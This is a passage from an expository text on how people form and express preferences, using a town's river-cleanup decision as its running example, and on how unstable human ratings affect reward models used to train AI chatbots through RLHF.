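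All of these repairs depend on people being willing to make the trade. Some people hold protected values, which they say they would not give up for any benefit, however large. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that such a value implies an infinite rate of exchange. If one resident places infinite value on the river, the town's average is infinite too, whatever everyone else says. If another resident places infinite value on jobs, the analysis can't produce a decision.

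Baron and Leshner, who call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", suspected that many of these statements were overgeneralisations and tested this in seven experiments. In one, people tried to think of a benefit that would justify an act such as causing the extinction of a fish species. The share of challenged values that they treated as protected fell from 48% to 34%, while the share barely changed for values they had not reconsidered. In another, people judged genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as allergic deaths or extinctions. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, they approved the wheat in 43% of the cases where they had said that only zero harm was acceptable or that they would refuse regardless.

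Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) read the same data differently in *What's bad is easy*. Under a stricter definition, which also required people to call the act or the risk immoral, 61.8% of refusals held even at those odds. Lichtenstein and her colleagues think some of these people regard the trade as taboo. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had studied taboo trade-offs, which typically ask people to value something such as freedom in terms foreign to it, such as dollars. A resident may refuse to put a dollar value on herons and still be willing to weigh them against jobs.

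Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to separate taboo from confusion by giving 248 people short scenarios and asking how much they disapproved and why. People strongly condemned an insurer that charged black customers more than white customers. They disapproved much less of a hospital that kept giving some patients a placebo after early signs that a cancer drug worked. Among the worse scenarios, those that people condemned most tended to be the easiest to judge (a correlation of −.80 between disapproval and difficulty). Lichtenstein and colleagues tentatively suggest that a taboo combines strong anger or disgust with an easy judgement. People who find a judgement hard may welcome help making it.

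These signs are useful but not conclusive. The researchers tried to distinguish disapproval, protest and taboo by asking about them in different ways, but all the measures were correlated. They also didn't test whether people who refused easily and angrily would still refuse after hearing a counterexample. A judgement can be easy because it follows from a principle or because the person has overlooked something, and Baron and Leshner's challenges help tell which. An analyst could first check that the resident understands the question, then offer a counterexample, a very small risk and a currency other than money. If the resident still refuses after all of these and doesn't want help, the analyst has good reason to treat the refusal as principled.

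### When neither plan ranks above the other

People who refuse on principle to trade one good for another may still be able to rank their options. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, argues that people may value endangered species as irreplaceable "higher goods" and follow norms against trading them for lower ones. A resident who always puts habitat above money and jobs can rank the river plans, because dredging restores more habitat, but the additive formula misdescribes that resident's values.

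Conflicts are harder to resolve when a person refuses to rank the two things at stake, such as the river's wildlife and a neighbour's livelihood. On one view, no amount of thought will find the right exchange rate between them because none exists. Critics reply that the town must choose anyway, but having to pick a plan does not give the resident a reason to think that plan is better or that the two plans are equally good.

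Such deadlocks may be uncommon. Baron and Leshner asked people which of two protected government programmes to cut. People gave one programme priority in 53% of cases, preferred to cut some of both in 35%, and said it would be wrong to cut either in only 7%. The question was hypothetical, though, and people who could choose may not have thought one programme more valuable.

Morton and Fasolo note that partial information about preferences can rule out some options, so the analyst can report something useful without a full ranking. Suppose the resident will say only that the original $200 cost swing deserves a rating between 30 and 60. Suppose also that a third plan, partial dredging, restores 60% of the habitat, costs $110 and loses 6 jobs. The totals below are in rating points and have not been divided by the sum of the ratings.

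| Plan | Cost swing rated 30 | Cost swing rated 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Dredging | 102 | 114 |
| Wetland | 94 | 118 |
| Partial dredging | 87.5 | 101 |

Partial dredging ranks below both other plans at every rating in the range, although it costs less than full dredging and restores more habitat than the wetland. The analyst can rule it out and report that full dredging ranks first at ratings below 50 and the wetland ranks first above 50. If the resident is unsure, more thought may narrow the range. If the resident believes that no rate exists, the analyst should record that answer rather than convert it to zero or infinity, and leave the choice between the remaining plans to the council or a vote.

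### More valid or only more consistent?

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites. The paper distinguishes three standards. Internal consistency means that answers agree within one method, convergent validity means that different methods give similar weights, and external validity means that answers agree with something outside the elicitation. Most of the evidence for ways to correct bias concerns internal consistency, which a person can achieve by carefully applying an arbitrary rule.

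A little evidence supports the other two. Baron cites an earlier study in which different measures of health agreed better after people had made each one consistent. That would be surprising if people had only been adjusting their numbers to pass the computer's consistency checks. But Morton and Fasolo report that different weighting methods still give systematically different weights.

Carlson and Bond describe a study by Wright and Kriewall (1980), who surveyed high school students about colleges a year before they applied. Students who first considered a list of college features and made a practice choice gave answers that predicted their actual applications better than other students' answers did. This suggests that preparation can bring out lasting preferences, at least for a decision that students expect to make and live with. Nobody has comparable evidence for something like the value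 residents place on the river, which they may never express except when asked.

There is therefore a good case that decomposition makes answers more consistent, and a weaker one that it makes them more valid. People's insensitivity to quantity reappears in the weights, but decomposition lets an analyst test each judgement. The river town's council should put little faith in dredging's lead of 0.025. It can be more confident in rejecting a plan that is eliminated under every weight residents consider reasonable.

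## When help with reflection changes the answer

After two hours with a decision analyst, a resident has reasons, comparisons and figures that they didn't have before. Psychologists call a measurement reactive when taking it changes what it measures. A physicist can correct for the slight cooling that a cold thermometer causes in a cup of tea if they know the thermometer's starting temperature and heat capacity, but nobody can make a similar correction for an interview about river mud.

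Researchers can at least detect the change. Suppose they randomly divide residents into four groups, and everyone rates the dredging plan from 0 to 100 at the end.

| Opening rating | Analyst's interview | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 |
| Yes | No | 54 |
| No | Yes | 62 |
| Yes | Yes | 66 |

In these invented figures, giving an opening rating raises the final rating by 4 points, the interview raises it by 12, and the two effects add up. If the residents who did both had averaged 58 instead, the interview would seem to have less effect on people who have already committed to a rating. The table can't show whether the 12-point change is an improvement. Analysts want to change people's answers, and the change is a fault only if it comes from the analyst rather than from what the resident cares about.

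### How an elicitor shapes a value

*Knowing What You Want* identifies four ways an elicitor can influence a value. The elicitor first defines the issue. An interviewer who presents two plans for cleaning a river has already decided that it needs cleaning, so a resident who would rather leave it alone cannot choose that option.

The elicitor also controls people's perspective on the issue through the examples, the order of questions and even the date. Residents will think more about food safety in the week after a fish kill. The method itself can favour some perspectives. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that step-by-step reasoning may lead people to hold back spiritual or moral feelings about nature for fear of sounding flaky. In one of Satterfield's tasks, 60 people read a one-page story about a logging dispute, then described and explained their emotional reactions.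 Such tasks helped people express a wider range of values unrelated to cost or usefulness, and worked best when the material was subtle and uncontroversial. A story is hardly neutral either, but it lets people express values that a value tree may leave out.

An analyst can easily make people too confident in their preferences, or not confident enough. Weights such as 0.625 can make a resident's rough ratings look exact, just as asking for an exact sum can. An interviewer who points out one contradiction after another can make a resident doubt a sound preference.

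Finally, the elicitor can change the person. Someone who has once weighed herons against household bills on a common scale may never again see the herons as beyond price. Others may gain a way of thinking about the river that they keep for life. This influence is the hardest to undo, but a good teacher would hope to have it.

### Two opposite mistakes

An elicitor can give too little help or too much. Schwarz (1994) observes that many survey researchers, like economists, implicitly assume that people have articulated values. If that assumption is wrong, they treat unformed values as settled. A council might then spend millions because of an answer that a different leaflet would have reversed, and residents would never get the help they needed to work out what they value.

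The opposite mistake is to help someone form values they already have. A resident who has fished the river for forty years may know exactly what they want from it. An interview takes two hours of this person's time and may replace a preference based on long experience with one based on whatever is easiest to put into words. It can also weaken a principled refusal to trade, which Decision Research says others must respect.

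Inconsistent answers alone don't show that a person lacks stable values. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people who ranked apartments one way when choosing and another way when rating them. The researchers could explain these reversals with a model in which people's values stay the same but the more important attribute counts for more in choices than in ratings. An analyst who took every reversal as a sign of unformed values would therefore offer help to some people who didn't need it.

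According to Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, people who misunderstand or mistrust an offer may evaluate a different one. For example, a resident with settled preferences may reject dredging because they expect the $120 bill to double within a few years. This resident needs a better guarantee about the bill, or at least a question about what they think it will be, and would not benefit from a value tree.

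Silence doesn't show that a person has no values, either. Satterfield attributes people's difficulty in talking about nature to "a poverty of opportunities for expression and not a poverty of values". A sensible interviewer would begin by asking residents to describe the plans in their own words and say what they have already thought about. This takes ten minutes and gives some protection against both mistakes.

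### Jam, courses and posters

Decision analysts assume that reflection generally helps. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams, which experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of .11 with the experts' ranking, compared with .55 for the students who did not write down reasons.

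A second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, is more worrying for decision analysis. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is close to the first half of a decision analyst's method. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Evaluating all the attributes seems to have made the courses look more alike. An analyst would also have asked students to weigh the attributes and then added up the scores, which might have restored some of the differences.

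Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that nobody is wrong to like the 44th-best jam. They instead judged choices by people's own satisfaction after choosing. They showed 43 female students a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then privately picked a poster to take home.

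| | Wrote about studies | Wrote about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Average rating of the chosen poster beforehand (out of 9) | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later (standard scores) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The satisfaction score combined answers to five questions, including whether the student had hung the poster up and how much money they would take for it. Students who had analysed their reasons liked their poster as much as the other students did when they chose it, but were less happy with it a few weeks later.

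Wilson and colleagues think it is hard to put the appeal of a Monet into words but easy to praise a joke. The students' written reasons fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, and their later ratings closely followed the attitude their reasons implied (an average correlation of .93). Their usual taste returned once they had the poster at home and stopped analysing it.

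Regret over switching can't be the whole explanation, because students who analysed their reasons and still chose an art poster scored −0.10 for satisfaction, compared with 0.23 for those who chose one without analysing. The groups are small, and the students' own choices determined which group they were in, so it is hard to say what else explains the difference.

Other researchers have found similar effects. In a study by Nalini Ambady, people who reflected on their reasons judged others less accurately. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive task, predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at one that called for analysis. These studies test the same idea with new materials and do not repeat the jam experiment itself. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a book in which the psychologists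 Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. But the poster result requires only that some good reasons are hard to put into words and that people give too much weight to the ones they can express, so it doesn't depend on a wise unconscious.

Wilson and colleagues note that asking people to focus on their feelings without explaining them does not have the same effect. They say that giving reasons probably does no harm with something like a can opener, where the reasons people can state are close to the real ones, and does less harm to people who know the subject. Among students who had taken few art courses, later satisfaction was 0.21 without analysis and −0.54 with it. Among those who had taken more, it was 0.14 without analysis and −0.02 with it, though the difference in effect between the groups was not statistically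 reliable.

The river plans combine features that are hard to defend in an interview, such as the look of a riverbank at dusk, with features that are easy to object to, such as a bill of $120. But residents can't tell from feeling alone how long the fish will stay unsafe. The finding about knowledge is awkward for decision analysts because the residents who know least about the river most need help, and they may also be the most easily misled by their own reasons. The risk may be smaller than it was for the art students, who had an existing taste to be led away from, because many residents have no such feeling about mud.

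### Do groups settle people's views or steer them?

A group discussion might protect residents from a single analyst's influence, since neighbours will raise points that the analyst forgot. But discussion alone often settles nothing. Gregory thinks that many community projects on environmental risk stall because their organisers don't recognise how complex people's values are and have no techniques for helping them with difficult trade-offs. Keeney and colleagues used such techniques in their West German energy forums, and participants had resolved their inconsistencies by the end, though this doesn't show that their views would last.

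Deliberative polls provide better evidence. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) examined whether people's rankings became closer to single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. For the river, the line might run from leaving it alone through the wetland to dredging, in order of cost. Someone who liked the wetland least would break the pattern.

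Rankings came closer to being single-peaked after deliberation, especially on issues to which the public had paid little attention. Agreement did not generally increase, which is evidence against the suspicion that briefing material steers everyone towards one answer. Briefing material could still influence how people compare the options. For example, a briefing that describes every option mainly by its cost could lead everyone to order the options by cost, even if they prefer different points in that order.

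Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest and found that jurors changed their minds more while taking in information than during the formal discussion afterwards. It was one small jury, but the result suggests that whoever prepares the information may matter more than whoever runs the meeting. People should move towards the view the material supports if it tells them something true and important. To separate this kind of learning from steering, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups different but accurate briefings and see whether the groups reached different conclusions. There is some reason to expect they would, because in DeKay's experiment on framing, the selection of true facts could reverse people's choices.

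### Safeguards

Analysts can bring in rival perspectives early. Fischhoff (1983), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment*, warns that someone with no organised view may give consistent answers simply because all the questions impose the same perspective. Once experts start thinking about a problem in one way, other ways become harder to think of. Fischhoff suggests raising several perspectives superficially before pursuing any in depth. In the river town, an analyst could spend five minutes each on the river as a source of food, a public expense, a home for wildlife and a place of work before drawing any branches.

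Agreement between people is also weaker evidence if someone has encouraged it. Fischhoff gives the example of economic forecasters who watch one another's models, adjust their own when a prediction stands out, and then treat the agreement between models as a sign that they are right. An analyst who goes back to each group of residents and asks for small changes to bring their totals closer together has the same problem.

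Balanced prompts are a sensible precaution, but they don't guarantee balanced reasons. In the poster experiment, students had half a page for each poster and were invited to say why they liked or disliked it, yet the reasons that came to mind were still lopsided. An interviewer could also ask how residents feel about each plan before asking why, and keep that first answer alongside the later ones.

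The council can test whether the order of topics affects residents' preferences by starting half the interviews with wildlife and the other half with household bills. If the two halves end up with similar preferences, the council can worry less about the order. Long interviews weaken this test because they limit the number of residents. With 60 hours to spend on two-hour interviews, the council would have 15 residents in each half, and the difference between the shares preferring dredging would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The council therefore couldn't reliably tell if an analyst's choice of starting point had changed the preferences of one resident in five.

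A retest after a delay is easier and can detect a different problem, which is that people temporarily adjust their values to support a decision. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a cubicle or a long commute, from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs with these features and rated the features again. The average rating in favour of the job they chose rose from 0.41 before they saw the offers to 0.95 when they decided, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the adjustment disappeared within 15 minutes.

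The students also rated, from 0 to 8, how much weight each kind of feature deserved. The weights for features on which the chosen job was better and for those on which it was worse both started at 5.7. When the students chose, the weights were 5.9 and 4.57, a gap of 1.33, and a week later the gap was 0.41. The weights seem to have returned to their starting values less completely than the ratings did, though 28 people are too few to be sure. A resident who already leans towards dredging may give weights that favour it, and an analyst who checks them the same afternoon will find them consistent. Analysts would do better to elicit weights before residents compare the plans, and again a week or two afterwards.

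Analysts should also decide in advance when to stop. Suppose a resident is so torn that she is equally likely to favor either plan after each new round of discussion. An analyst who thinks dredging is the sensible answer, and stops as soon as the resident gives it, will record a preference for dredging within five rounds 97% of the time. A fairer rule would be to stop once two new perspectives in a row have left the ranking unchanged, then retest. If the ranking is still changing after an agreed number of rounds, the analyst should record that the resident has no settled preference.

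*Measuring Labile Values* accepts this outcome, arguing that people must sometimes admit they don't know what they want and act accordingly. For the council, that might mean replanting one mile of bank and deciding about the rest of the river later, because dredging a wetland is irreversible and the council could still do it in ten years.

### Whose preference is it?

Suppose the analyst takes all these precautions and the resident ends up preferring dredging. We can still fairly ask what makes this preference the resident's own rather than a joint product of the resident and the analyst.

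One reason to accept a preference formed with an interviewer's help is that the process was fair. Payne and colleagues take roughly this approach with their building code, and courts and elections rely on the same idea. A fair process rules out tricks, but two equally fair interviews may still lead the same person to different plans, perhaps because one began with the birds and the other with the bills. Fairness would then make either plan acceptable, even though the resident could have reached the other one.

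Another answer is that the resident endorses the result on reflection. Endorsement at the time is too weak a test, since the students who later tired of their posters had rated them 8.4 out of 9. A stronger test would be to tell the resident how the interview went and what people who took the other route concluded, then ask again some weeks later. Some preferences would rightly fail that test. But people can come to endorse almost any position they have held for long enough. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* points out that a view somebody holds more or less by accident can become part of their identity once others attack it. If this resident had spent a month defending the wetland against angry neighbours, they might now endorse the wetland instead.

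Philosophers offer a more demanding standard, reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure, until the two are consistent. Decision analysis does something similar with weights. The resident's original ratings implied that the habitat swing was worth five times the jobs swing. If the resident says four times when asked, at least one of the answers has to change.

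| Answer that the resident revises | Ratings for habitat, cost and jobs | Dredging | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat against jobs, from 4 to 5 | 100, 40, 20 | 106 | 102 |
| Cost against jobs, from 2 to 1.6 | 100, 40, 25 | 108.5 | 107 |
| Habitat against cost, from 2.5 to 2 | 100, 50, 25 | 112.5 | 115 |

All three sets of ratings are coherent, but they don't all rank the same plan first. If the resident has no firm view about which answer was least secure, the result may depend on which one the analyst queries first. Reflective equilibrium removes contradictions, but there can be several equilibria, and which one a person reaches depends on the order in which they revise their answers.

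Sugden has a more basic objection. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argued that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the errors would reveal what the inner agent wants. They see no reason to believe this agent exists. People form preferences through attention, memory, mood and association, and if an analyst could remove all of these, there might be nothing left that could have preferences.

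This is a strong objection to the claim that a long interview uncovers what the resident wanted all along. It is a much weaker objection to a fair process, which never depended on an inner agent. Endorsement is also still possible if it means only that an ordinary person, with ordinary moods, knows how they reached their answer and is content with it. Reflective equilibrium can still be used to build a coherent view, provided that nobody claims the view has to be unique.

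People are often committed to things they came to by accident. A nurse who would have been a teacher if one letter had arrived earlier is still committed to nursing. The river case is different because the council wants to cite a resident's preference as its reason for acting. If several fair ways of helping a resident reflect lead to the same plan, and the resident still accepts it after hearing about them, the council has a good claim to be doing what that person wants. If they lead to different plans, the resident can live with either, and the council needs another reason for choosing between them.

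## How stable are the human ratings used to train AI?

AI developers also act on preferences that people express when asked, but they collect thousands of them and don't spend two hours helping each rater reflect. A rater typically reads a user's request and two possible answers, picks the better answer and moves on. Many of these judgements are easy, but others, such as whether a chatbot should give its opinion of a celebrity's character, are about as unfamiliar as a choice between river plans.

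### A score plus noise

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, such as training on problems whose answers a program can check, and use RLHF mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

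The standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula. In Lambert's description, each answer has a latent strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. This is the psychophysical approach, with chatbot answers in place of Thurstone's handwriting specimens. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to reduce

loss = −ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

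Suppose answer A scores 1.10 more than answer B. The loss is 0.29 when a rater chooses A and 1.39 when a rater chooses B. If 75% of raters choose A, the average loss is 0.56, the lowest possible for any gap between the scores. In general, the average loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of the share of raters choosing A. The formula has no term for the wording of the question or the rater's circumstances, so the reward model can only treat their effects as noise.

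### Two wordings, one score

Suppose a developer asks half its raters which of two answers, A or B, is more helpful, and asks the other half which would assist the user more effectively. The two questions mean much the same, but 75% of raters choose A under the first wording and only 45% under the second.

| Training data | Share choosing A | Gap in score, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 75% | 1.10 |
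| Second wording | 45% | −0.20 |
| Both, pooled | 60% | 0.41 |

A reward model trained on the pooled data will learn a gap of 0.41, which doesn't match the answers under either wording. The language model will then learn to favour A, even though most people who saw the second wording preferred B. The gap also depends on what proportion of people saw each wording. If three quarters of the ratings came from the first wording, the pooled share would be 67.5% and the gap 0.73. Collecting more ratings in the original proportions would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

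The same thing could happen if raters' moods or working conditions affected their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the share choosing A as an average over the states *s* that raters are in:

P(A preferred) = average over *s* of σ(*r*(A | *s*) − *r*(B | *s*)).

If these states vary independently around a stable preference, their effect on the average rating will shrink as the number of ratings grows. But if distressing work shifts many raters' judgements in the same direction for months, averaging will not remove the shift, even if the raters never influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test. There is already evidence from the framing experiments that wording can shift judgements in a common direction.

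### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before working on better ways to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of rating. The examples below are scores out of 100 that one person gave the same chatbot reply on different occasions.

| Kind of rating | What it reflects | Example | Cases |
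|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the rater answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that merely repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

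Researchers can look for unstable ratings by testing consistency. Different scores for the same item at different times suggest a non-attitude, which Converse found in opinion surveys. Different scores for equivalent wordings suggest a constructed preference. Researchers can also reverse the order of two answers to detect careless rating, or compare a person's ratings of several items that involve the same value. These tests would not detect someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive, because that person's ratings are consistent. Researchers would need interviews or comparisons between groups to notice the difference.

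Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people scored chatbots' replies in their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts that someone might send to a chatbot. The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings were close. The same person's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

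The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 conflicts. In the other 71, the rater may simply have thought one reply was better. When the researchers used a much larger pool of similar PRISM pairs, the rate of conflict rose to about 55%.

The table covers the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. Since Ghafouri and colleagues classified only conflicts, their figures don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. They also relied on their own judgement, and classified a conflict as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no reason to care about the reply. This partly explains why all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges were classified that way. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

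Inconsistent scores may also matter less than they seem to, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers. A rater who scores generously on Monday and harshly on Friday can still prefer the same answer on both days.

### The same request in other words

To test for framing effects, Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equally harmful. People's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

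| Subject of the prompts | More than 30 points apart | Average harm, first prompt | Average harm, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

More than a fifth of raters changed their scores for the app a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as random noise does, and the averages differ by only about a point. Raters were about as inconsistent on the two reactor prompts, which one person scored 100 and 0, but there the average fell by 15 points, and a larger sample would probably show a similar fall.

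The raters may have had a reason for the difference. One reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering. This may be the information leakage that McKenzie and colleagues describe. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how often wording shifts the average.

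### Which raters to trust

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters change the labels that a developer would use. For each rater and theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores.

A ratio of 1 means that a person's scores on a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. Most people's average ratios were below 1, so their ratings were more consistent than random scores. The more consistent half, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

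This finding could matter a great deal for safety training, but the ratio compares a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, not repeated scores for the same prompt. Some of those prompts really are worse than others. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at 90 will have a lower ratio than someone who gives a low score to a question about avoiding self-harm and a high score to a request for methods, although the second person may be judging more carefully. The raters who appear more consistent may therefore just be drawing fewer distinctions.

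In simulated panels of five, the labels of 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Choosing half of the raters at random would presumably change the result of some close votes too. The simulation shows that a small panel's label depends on which raters are chosen, but not which label is better. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test the effect on a trained model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve one.

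### Asking again and asking aloud

In a proper retest, the same person makes the same comparison again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they should have known what they wanted. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original answer | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
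|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall rate is close to the thirteen in twenty that Converse found for political opinions. It is slightly better than it looks, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure. The difference between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of at least 11 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

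If the difference is real, it fits the psychophysical approach, which predicts that two answers close together on someone's inner scale should switch order more often than two far apart. Ignoring ties, the rates in the table would result if people had fixed leanings and reported them correctly 85% of the time when the leaning was strong and 71% when it was slight. The retest is therefore evidence of a lot of noise, but it doesn't show that people lacked preferences.

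*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences between chatbot answers. Fifty people compared answers and then explained some of their choices. On four trials each, they were shown the answer they had rejected and told they had chosen it. In 91% of these trials they did not point out the switch, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. But they could no longer see both answers, and some may have noticed the switch and said nothing. Some may also have had a good reason for their original choice and forgotten it.

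Ratings can also depend on whether people read an answer or hear it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two replies. One group read the replies and another heard them spoken by a synthetic voice. With about nine raters per reply in each group, the two groups' average ratings favoured the same reply for 53 prompts, hardly better than chance. A rough calculation suggests that they would have agreed on about three quarters of the prompts if both had been judging the same quality with the reliability the study measured.

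Readers more often mentioned detail when explaining their ratings, while listeners more often mentioned helping the user. Length also raised ratings more for readers than for listeners, who can't skim. People may reasonably want different things from text and speech. But a developer who trains a voice assistant on ratings of written text would be measuring the wrong preference, even if that preference were stable.

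### Training the raters

Reward models fit badly when people don't choose the way the formula assumes. Developers can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with a simple driving game.

Suppose a vehicle loses a point for each move, earns a point for each coin, and earns 50 points for reaching the goal. Two vehicles start ten moves from the goal, and people see only the first three moves of each.

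| | Points in three moves | Moves still needed | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A: detours for two coins | −1 | 11 | 38 |
| Path B: heads for the goal | −3 | 7 | 40 |

Someone who judges by the points gained so far will prefer A, while someone who judges by the quality of the decisions will prefer B, even though both want a high final score. If a person chooses B and the algorithm assumes that people judge by points so far, it may wrongly infer that this person dislikes coins.

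The researchers tried three ways to bring people's choices into line with one of these two rules. Showing people the relevant number beside each path (about 40 people per group) and teaching them to calculate it (ten per group) both worked for both rules. The third way was to change only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards the rule based on points so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a smaller effect that could have been chance.

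People who had learned to judge decisions by a rule in one game did not apply that rule more closely in a new game, perhaps because they were tired. In a version with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly shifted choices towards a different one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not what people value. This is a fair claim for the game, because everyone had learned how many points each object was worth. The researchers therefore knew what people were supposed to want and could check whether the algorithm recovered it. It usually did so better after people had been influenced. The influence improved the measurement, much like teaching people to use a rating scale before their answers count.

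Ratings of a chatbot's answers can't be checked against a list of correct values. Suppose a developer teaches raters to prefer answers that present both sides of a political dispute equally. Their ratings would become more consistent, and the reward model would predict them more accurately, but the model would have learned the developer's rule. The developer may have good reasons for the rule, but it shouldn't describe the result as what people prefer.

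One could test whether training steers raters' values by teaching separate groups to follow different rules and analysing each group's choices with the formula for its rule. If the groups start with similar values and the training changes only how people express them, the analyses should recover similar values. If each group instead ends up with values that suit its training, the training has supplied them. Most chatbot training would need a new version of this test, because raters usually judge single replies, and the rules in the driving game hardly differ for those.

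### Averaging, weak preferences and better noise models

Random errors in ratings average out, so defenders of standard RLHF can reply that reward models don't need stable individuals. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet the predicted trend held almost as well as without it, though noisy labels probably require more comparisons. However, those errors came from the Bradley-Terry formula itself, so they were the kind that averaging removes.

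With real raters, the benefit of averaging depends on how much they agree. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

For the written replies in Broukhim and colleagues' study, the reliability of a single rating, ρ, was 0.24. Averaging four raters would raise reliability to 0.56, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.74, just short of what is usually considered good. Many projects collect only one judgement per pair, although a reward model can also average across similar pairs. Neither kind of averaging would have removed the 15-point shift between the two reactor prompts.

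The damage from errors also depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu reversed 10% of training labels at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed what the model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference did much less harm. This test is harsher than real wavering, which would reverse only some of the close pairs. But if slight preferences are the least stable, as the retest suggests, errors will be most common among the close pairs, where they do the most damage.

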